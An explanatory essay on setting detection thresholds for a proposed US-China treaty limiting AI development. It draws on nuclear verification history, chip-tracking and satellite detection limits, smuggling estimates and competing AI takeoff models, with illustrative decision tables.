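# Choosing detection thresholds for AI treaties under deep uncertainty: minimax regret, robust decision-making and info-gap analysis

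## What a detection requirement is and why it is hard to choose

A treaty's detection requirement specifies the smallest violation that inspectors must be able to find, the probability with which they must find it, and the time they have to do so. Governments have argued over such requirements since the 1950s, mostly for nuclear tests, missiles and bomb material. The choice is harder for proposed treaties to limit the development of artificial intelligence, because experts disagree widely about what a small hidden AI project could achieve.

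Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a treaty in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation, and to open those runs to monitoring. A training run is the long calculation, usually spread over thousands of specialised chips, that produces an AI model. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when the evidence points to a breach. The secretariat has to watch for covert projects, meaning AI development that one party hides from the other in breach of the treaty.

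### Size, probability and time

The size part of the requirement is the detection threshold, the smallest hidden computing cluster that inspectors must find. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Daley's treaty limits computation, but the threshold is measured in chips, so drafters have to account for time when converting between them. At equal efficiency, 1,000 chips do in a year what 10,000 chips do in about five weeks. A patient violator can therefore stay below the threshold by using fewer chips for longer.

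A detection probability also needs a time period. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding a given project each year, and each year's search is independent, their chance of finding it rises to 75 percent after two years and 87.5 percent after three. Whether three years is soon enough depends on what the project can do in the meantime. Daley points out that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the violator has trained and copied the model.

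False alarms complicate the choice of a detection requirement, because inspectors who investigate fainter signals will find smaller clusters but also suspect more innocent sites. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has one covert AI cluster and 200 lawful sites with similar power use. A yearly test catches the covert cluster 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful sites. Each year it will produce at most one true find and about ten false alarms, each of which means a demand to enter somebody's data centre.

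Letting inspectors into a site disrupts its work and can expose secrets, and these burdens are greater than the inspectors' salaries. Rose Gottemoeller helped to negotiate New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In *The New START Verification Regime* (2020), she recalls that nuclear bases essentially had to shut down during inspections under the earlier START treaty, sometimes for days. That treaty had 12 types of inspection and 28 inspections in all. New START combined the 12 types into two. Its inspectors pick one missile at random instead of examining every missile in a unit, partly because longer visits would put secrets at risk.

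An AI cluster may hold more secrets than a missile base. Daley notes that a monitor checking one training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities do national-security work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), treat the tension between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A smaller threshold, a higher detection probability or a shorter deadline generally requires more access, which exposes more sensitive information.

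### Standards from nuclear arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has put numbers on size, probability and time. It measures size in significant quantities. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For time, the agency starts from the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already prepared everything else. The glossary's 2001 edition listed timeliness goals that correspond to these estimates.

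| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
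| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2001 edition also gave detection probabilities of 90 percent for the "high" level and 20 percent for the "low" level, and put the usual chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less. The goals in the table applied to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear activities. For other states, it could allow more time. The 2022 edition keeps the quantities and conversion times. Its example of a performance target is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

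The 90 and 20 percent figures apply to material accountancy, in which inspectors check the stocks a state has declared. Inspectors can calculate the odds of detection there because they know what they are sampling from. They have no such list for a secret enrichment plant, and a covert AI cluster is much more like a secret plant than a declared stock, which makes the scheme hard to copy for AI.

Physics alone did not fix the quantities either. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that adopting the smaller figure would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so any change is politically charged. Still, the two figures differ only by a factor of two, and nobody is proposing a figure that is a hundredth of the IAEA's.

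The United States mostly used words to judge its treaties with the Soviet Union, where the IAEA used numbers. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that verification experts of the SALT era avoided the term "verifiability" because it implied an unattainable certainty. They spoke instead of the "adequacy" of verification and graded their confidence in it on a five-step scale from high to very low. A treaty was adequately verifiable if the United States had high confidence that it would detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger.

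Officials in the Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax. They believed the Soviet Union might violate provisions even when doing so gave it no military advantage, and that a country that ignored such violations would suffer politically. They replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, which was supposed to catch lesser violations too. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) concludes that the two standards were much the same in practice, particularly when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate.

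Paul Nitze, the administration's senior arms-control adviser, gave the best-known definition of the effective standard. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) quotes him as saying that the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant breach early enough to respond, and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

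Nitze applied the test to the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. In a speech that December, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he admitted that the Soviets might manage to hide some. Only inspections at any time and in any place could offer hope of a guarantee against this, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right in the United States. But Nitze argued that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops on them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing.

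Senator Jesse Helms was unconvinced and cited intelligence figures suggesting that the Soviets might have up to 300 missiles beyond the 650 they had declared, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988). Nitze replied that no verification regime could rule out hidden missiles, and that a force nobody could flight-test would become steadily less reliable. Someone who disputed the count could still follow this reasoning, because both men knew roughly what a missile force needs to function.

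How large a violation must be to be significant can depend on circumstances, even for nuclear weapons. Ford, a former US arms-control official writing about a proposed ban on producing bomb material, observed that 30 extra warheads would not entirely upend the balance for China when it already had 200 or 300. For a country with none, material for one or two bombs matters a great deal. In a fully disarmed world, the threshold would fall almost to a single weapon.

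### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over a detection requirement concerned underground nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' recollections, a participant in the talks recalled that in 1958 the Americans insisted that any plan include on-site inspection, "to be foolproof".

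The foolproof standard for verifying a test ban proved negotiable. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections in August 1960, while the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send spies. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviets were again talking of two or three. Officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed on how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests.

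Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seismographs record 70 unexplained tremors a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would give about a 20 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and the extra four, for a total of seven, would raise it to about 42 percent. A seismologist can improve these estimates or reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but seismology can't determine whether 42 percent is enough.

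Daley also concludes from the episode that each number was a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Under Eisenhower, American officials had insisted that any quota of inspections must rest on scientific facts and detection capabilities, a position somewhat hard to reconcile with the later drop from 20 to seven. For Daley, scientific evidence on instruments' detection limits, the costs of evasion and the rate of false alarms narrows the range of defensible standards, and politicians choose within that range.

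They can also use the uncertainty for other ends. Daley's example is muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but how much it helped a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and declare the treaty unverifiable. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification says that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all.

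For AI, Daley expects a feedback loop. Fear of espionage limits access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and renews the fear of espionage. This account seems right, but it fits the probability part of a requirement better than the size part. How much risk to accept is a political choice, but what a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do within a year is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. A government that gets the answer wrong will not know how much risk it has accepted.

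### Why AI makes the choice harder

Nitze's test requires early detection of significant violations. For AI, a violation is significant if a covert project could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others. Whether it could depends on the takeoff model, an account of how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the AI research, and of how far that growth depends on computing power. A project with 1,000 chips would fall behind and hardly matter if progress needs enormous numbers of them, but it might overtake everyone if progress can come mostly from better software. The number of chips that makes a violation significant is therefore very uncertain, as if nuclear physicists could not agree whether a bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 80 grams.

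The IAEA's figures for enriched uranium date from 1980, but the right detection threshold for AI may change over time. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume unfavourable conditions. They allow for rapid progress in algorithms, which would greatly increase the capability available from a given amount of computing power. For example, if efficiency doubled every year, after five years a cluster of about 3,000 chips could do what took 100,000 at the start. They also assume that developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need monitoring too. Daley adds that some methods improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which involves no new training run for the treaty to detect.

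Decision theorists distinguish risk from deep uncertainty. Under risk, the people deciding do not know what will happen, but they have probabilities they can trust, as an insurer does for house fires or the IAEA does when it samples a declared stock. Under deep uncertainty, they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024), a chapter from a book on climate risk, argues that classical decision analysis, which weighs each outcome by its probability, suits simple problems but has severe limitations in complex ones with serious consequences. Choosing a detection requirement involves both conditions. The people deciding may be able to trust an estimate of the chance that inspectors pick the right warehouse, but for now they face deep uncertainty about which takeoff model is true.

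The problem is easier to handle as a small table. The rows are the options, here two possible requirements. The loose one requires inspectors to find hidden clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the strict one requires them to find clusters of 1,000. The columns are possible states of the world, and in each one a different takeoff model is true. Each cell holds a loss, which is the total harm and cost of that requirement in that state.

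Suppose that a covert project of 5,000 H100-equivalents is under way and that losses are scored from 0 to 10. All the numbers are illustrative. Inspections cause a loss of 1 under a loose detection requirement and 4 under a strict one, including intrusion and false alarms. If a small cluster can give its owner a decisive advantage, the loose requirement adds an expected loss of 9, because inspectors will probably miss the project. The strict requirement adds 1, because they might still miss it.

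| | Small clusters cannot win a decisive advantage | Small clusters can win a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Loose requirement | 1 | 10 |
| Strict requirement | 4 | 5 |

The loose requirement has the smaller loss in the left-hand column and the strict one has the smaller loss in the right-hand column, so neither is better in both. If the parties agreed on a probability for the right-hand column, they could compare the average loss in each row. The averages are equal when that probability is 37.5 percent. A delegation that believes it is 10 percent gets average losses of 1.9 for loose and 4.1 for strict, and so prefers the loose requirement. A delegation that believes it is 70 percent gets 7.3 and 4.7, and so prefers the strict one.

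## Listing requirements that inspectors could meet

The comparison of a loose and a strict requirement assumed that inspectors could meet both. A real list of options must leave out any requirement that no verification system could meet. A treaty that required inspectors to find every hidden rack of chips would give its parties a false sense of security or grounds for endless accusations.

### Limits in published proposals

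Proposed AI treaties usually limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them, with Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre as first authors, set numerical limits. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also cap the speed of a cluster. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so those caps can be converted into numbers of chips.

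| First author | Training runs banned above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10²⁴ FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

The highest limit on a training run, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10²⁴, and this changes what inspectors have to look for. If chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁵ in just under ten months, but would need 80 years to reach 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ in just under ten months. Inspectors enforcing the lowest limit would therefore have to look for clusters that would need decades to breach the highest one.

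The lowest thresholds come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses people until someone knows how to build it safely. Their draft agreement would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities.

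The limits are low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They also allow for progress in algorithms. Some strong models of 2025 were already only slightly above the training limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) contains an amendment that extends the 16-chip rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The amendment is meant to make it harder to train a model across many small sites.

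A treaty can reasonably ban more than its inspectors promise to find, so it can set a 16-chip rule without setting its detection threshold at 16 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one such cluster is hardly an emergency. The rule is still useful because inspectors who find an unregistered cluster do not have to prove what its owner used it for. The detection threshold has to reflect what inspectors can find, which depends mostly on physics, paperwork and people.

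### What is visible from outside

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. Cooling equipment is therefore the best outward sign of a data centre. The research group Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a site's computers use. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how this sign becomes harder to detect as sites get smaller.

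| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
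| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners beside a 12-metre container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |

Electricity records also become less useful as the threshold falls. A data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. At 10 MW, the search is still manageable. An estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Above 1 MW, the number is between 1,325 and 30,000, and inspectors would also have to rule out hospitals and cold stores. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation to see its records, whereas they can use satellite images without anyone's permission.

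Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below this size. Their main empirical evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are very few, since a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which the program starts to fail could be well under 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the program mistook another building for a data centre, or how many large sites it found. If there were ten, a program that misses a quarter of all large sites would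 still have about a 6 percent chance of finding all ten.

They write that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of open sources, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that open research does not reflect.

The figure also holds only if nobody is trying to hide a facility. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe the uncertainty as large. Open-source researchers also miss sites that nobody is hiding. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some American sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many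 data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. A 100 MW site holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How much computing power could be out of sight

Another way to judge a threshold is to count the chips in the world and subtract the ones whose whereabouts are known. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of them to facilities, though it looked only for large ones. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is ten times the threshold of the loose requirement, so it offers little reassurance.

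Smuggling can create such a gap. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules for years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

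The analysts estimated the total in two ways. They based the first estimate on indictments and press reports, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, nearly nine-tenths of them in two cases. They lowered this figure to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, they multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. The medians were 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

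The two results are fairly close, but each depends on a guess. For the first, the analysts assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had noticed between 10 and 80 percent of the trade. That range alone allows an eightfold difference in the total. An earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, was 452,000, but it is only weak confirmation because both estimates draw on the same 2024 study of the Chinese market.

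Trade records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy a little over 400 H100s at 2025 prices.

Smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers and are legal to sell inside China, so they don't amount to a covert project. But a government that wanted to assemble a hidden cluster could start with them, because foreign records place them somewhere else. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take only about 15 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total.

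*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China to monitor nearly all AI chips. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American countermeasures are competent. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, gives a single figure near the top of that range, with inspectors locating 98.5 percent of existing chips and 1.5 percent possibly staying hidden. Most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through chip companies' customer records.

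Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these shares, 0.1 to 1.4 percent, would be 22,000 to 310,000. The scenario assumes about 200 million by the start of 2029, when the same shares would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. If the estimate is even roughly right, a covert project could exceed all three thresholds in the worked example. A treaty would probably be easier to enforce if it began while the stock of chips was small.

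### The weakest part

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing work is what its owners say it is, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters.

A violator needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. Baker and colleagues infer that a regime's chance of catching a violation is about equal to the chance at its weakest point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four checks would catch a violation 95, 90, 85 and 40 percent of the time. The regime's chance would then be about 40 percent, and raising the third check from 85 to 99 percent, even at great expense, would not improve it.

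Baker and colleagues add that this rule does not account for small violations that add up. If inspectors look only for violations of at least 1,000 chips in each check, a violator could misuse 600 chips in a declared data centre and run another 600 in a hidden one. Setting the threshold for each check at half the total violation size that matters would partly fix this.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden clusters is the check most likely to fail as thresholds drop. Satellites alone won't prevent that. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement, because a determined state can evade them, and put more weight on tracking chips and talking to people.

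#### Counting chips

Inspectors could track each AI chip from the factory to its destruction and check random samples to confirm that the chips are in their recorded locations. Suppose a register lists a million chips. If 100,000 are missing, 22 random checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 10,000 are missing, inspectors need 230 checks, and if 1,000 are missing, about 2,300. In practice they would need more, since a single missing chip may just be a clerical error. Even so, a few thousand checks a year is not unrealistic, and sampling works much better than satellites when the threshold is strict.

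However, sampling works only for chips on the register. Records of new chips could be nearly complete, because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty begins. Chips made before the treaty, including any that were smuggled, would be the main problem.

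Inspectors could use power meters and other sensors inside known data centres to compare the work the chips do with the work their owners declare. Harack and colleagues believe inspectors could verify AI development in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks. The meters would not be exact, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 percent is 1,000 chips, which equals the strict threshold.

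#### Inspectors inside laboratories

People can reveal a project that has no visible cooling towers and uses no registered chips. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose interviews with staff and regular private meetings where employees can report violations without their employer's knowledge. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include monitoring where AI researchers work. These measures need no new technology, so they could begin sooner than most of the technical monitoring.

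Relying on insiders to expose a covert project works better when more people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose each person in a covert project has a 0.3 percent chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance of exposure is 59 percent a year. With 30 people, it falls to 9 percent. A state would presumably lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation will reduce the number of people a project needs. This method will probably weaken more than the others here as AI improves.

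### The three options

The worked example uses three requirements. All the detection chances are illustrative.

| Requirement | Detection threshold | Approximate power | Annual detection chance | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100 MW | 70% | 97.3% |
| Middle | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 60% | 93.6% |
| Strict | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | 50% | 87.5% |

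Each annual chance of detection applies to a covert project exactly at the threshold. The larger the project, the easier it would be to find under the same requirement.

The chance of detection falls only from 70 to 50 percent while the cluster shrinks a hundredfold, because stricter requirements come with stronger inspections. Under the loose requirement, inspectors rely mainly on satellite images, electricity records and intelligence. The middle one adds a chip register with random checks. The strict one also places inspectors inside laboratories and gives them wide rights to interview staff and visit suspicious sites, which costs more money and exposes more secrets. The chance is only 70 percent even under the loose requirement, because a state might conceal a very large site.

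The strict figure is the most optimistic of the three. If methods work independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. Suppose that images and electricity records would expose a cluster of 1,000 chips in 5 percent of years, chip records in 25 percent and people in 30 percent. All of them would then miss it in 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.70, or about 50 percent, of years. Nearly all of the chance of detection comes from chip records and people, and no government has yet tested either against a hidden AI project. The list stops at 1,000 because a cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container, and there is little reason to think any inspection system would reliably find it.

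The three-year figures assume that a project which escapes notice in its first year is no harder to find in later years. This may overstate the chance of detection. If inspectors were certain to find half of all covert projects in the first year and could never find the other half, the chance of detection within three years would be 50 percent, instead of the 87.5 percent implied by a constant annual chance of 50 percent. The worked example keeps the constant annual chance to simplify the arithmetic.

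## Working out what a missed violation would mean under each takeoff model

Under any of the three requirements, inspectors would miss some covert projects. The harm from a miss depends on what the project achieves before they find it, which differs widely between takeoff models. Depending on the model, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips might take more than a decade to become dangerous, or little more than a year.

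Researchers disagree on what takeoff means, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which is decades or centuries in a slow takeoff and minutes or days in a fast one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Bostrom's measure suits a treaty better, because a hidden project can improve its AI without adding anything to the economy.

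### Three models of a small project's prospects

In the gradual model, AI improves in many small steps, and people put each improvement to use before the next big one arrives. Christiano holds this view of AI's abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a related view of its effects in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to transform economies. Sarma and colleagues cite them for economic scepticism, which is more about how quickly capable AI would change the world than about whether anyone will build it.

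On either view, a small covert project gains little. Its AI would be at most somewhat better than its rivals', and its owner would still need factories, weapons and trained people to turn that lead into power. Those are hard to hide. Nitze made a similar argument about missiles that nobody could flight-test. The argument is weaker for uses that need few people and little equipment, such as breaking into computer networks. Sarma and colleagues report that some experts worry most about fast progress inside laboratories combined with slow adoption outside, because outsiders would see very little until the owner acted.

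In the compute-limited model, AI can speed up AI research a great deal, but progress still depends on large amounts of computing power, so a project with few chips falls behind. The AI Futures Project reasons this way about covert projects in its Plan A scenario. In *Introducing Plan A*, it calculates that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

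The covert project is slow partly because it has few chips and partly because Plan A holds back the discovery of better algorithms, so most progress comes from adding chips, which the project cannot get. Without a deal, the same scenario has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arriving in 2030.

One critic attacked this point when the scenario came out, arguing that because Plan A leaves researchers free to publish, somebody might well find an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant also argued against secrecy, because if the American and Chinese governments both learned of such an algorithm while watching each other's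 laboratories, each could run it without the other knowing. Neither side can put a probability on the discovery, and the estimate of more than a decade depends on it not happening.

In the software-driven model, takeoff doesn't require extra chips. Once AI can do AI research on its own, better algorithms make the AI researchers smarter or let the same chips run more of them, and those researchers then find even better algorithms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is part of a body of work on this loop. In principle, the loop could run in a hidden cluster that never grows.

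Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on a number that Epoch AI's newsletter calls the returns to software research, r. If doubling all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2ʳ, there are three cases:

- With r = 1, each doubling of efficiency needs a doubling of total effort. The AI workforce also doubles, so every doubling takes about as long as the last.
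- With r = 2, a doubling of efficiency needs only 1.41 times the total effort. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the whole endless series would fit into about 20 months, though physical limits would intervene long before then.
- With r = 0.5, a doubling of efficiency needs four times the total effort, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

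Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume software efficiency improves threefold a year. One newsletter writer now thinks the true figure is nearer tenfold, which would raise the estimates of r several times over.

### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

The main objection to the software-driven model is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's argument that if computing power and research labour are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until computing power runs short. Adding research labour would then soon stop helping, just as hiring more cooks soon stops increasing the output of a bakery with one oven.

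Economists express this by writing research output as (½Cᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where C is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The equal weights are a simplification. The exponent p measures how easily one input can replace the other. If p is negative and computing power stays at today's level, output can't exceed 2^(−1/p) times today's level, however many AI researchers a project runs.

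| p | Ceiling on research output with unlimited labour | Shortest time for six years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 3 years |
| −0.5 | 4 times today's | 18 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times today's | 10 weeks |

The last column assumes that progress is proportional to research output. All three values of p describe complements, so computing power can be a bottleneck and still leave inspectors little time. They need to know how tight the bottleneck is. Epoch AI wrote that there was no good estimate of this for AI research, though economists commonly find complements in other parts of the economy.

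Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the results diverged. Even if they had agreed, they would be weak evidence about a laboratory where AI does the research, because they come from only four companies over a decade in which people did nearly all of it.

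Computing power could also be a bottleneck because some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Epoch AI's article describes an experiment comparing a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times. That projection goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so it could be badly wrong. If it is roughly right, a new algorithm would help much less on 1,000 hidden chips than on a million.

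Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and it is unclear whether those gains depend on scale. Given all this, the author considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible. If AI research becomes automated, the author puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at roughly 15 percent. A capability that takes a million chips at the start of such a year would take ten at the end, so no detection threshold would be useful.

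Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit that most models omit. No number of extra engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps must wait for others. AI researchers also have to divide up their work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. If the methods for coordinating this work improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion could come later or not at all. Trammell stresses that hardly anyone has studied how quickly these methods improve.

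This argument should reassure treaty drafters only somewhat. A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once affects a project with a million chips sooner than one with a thousand, so it may slow the whole field while reducing a small project's disadvantage.

### What AI already does for AI research

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

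The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and more tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

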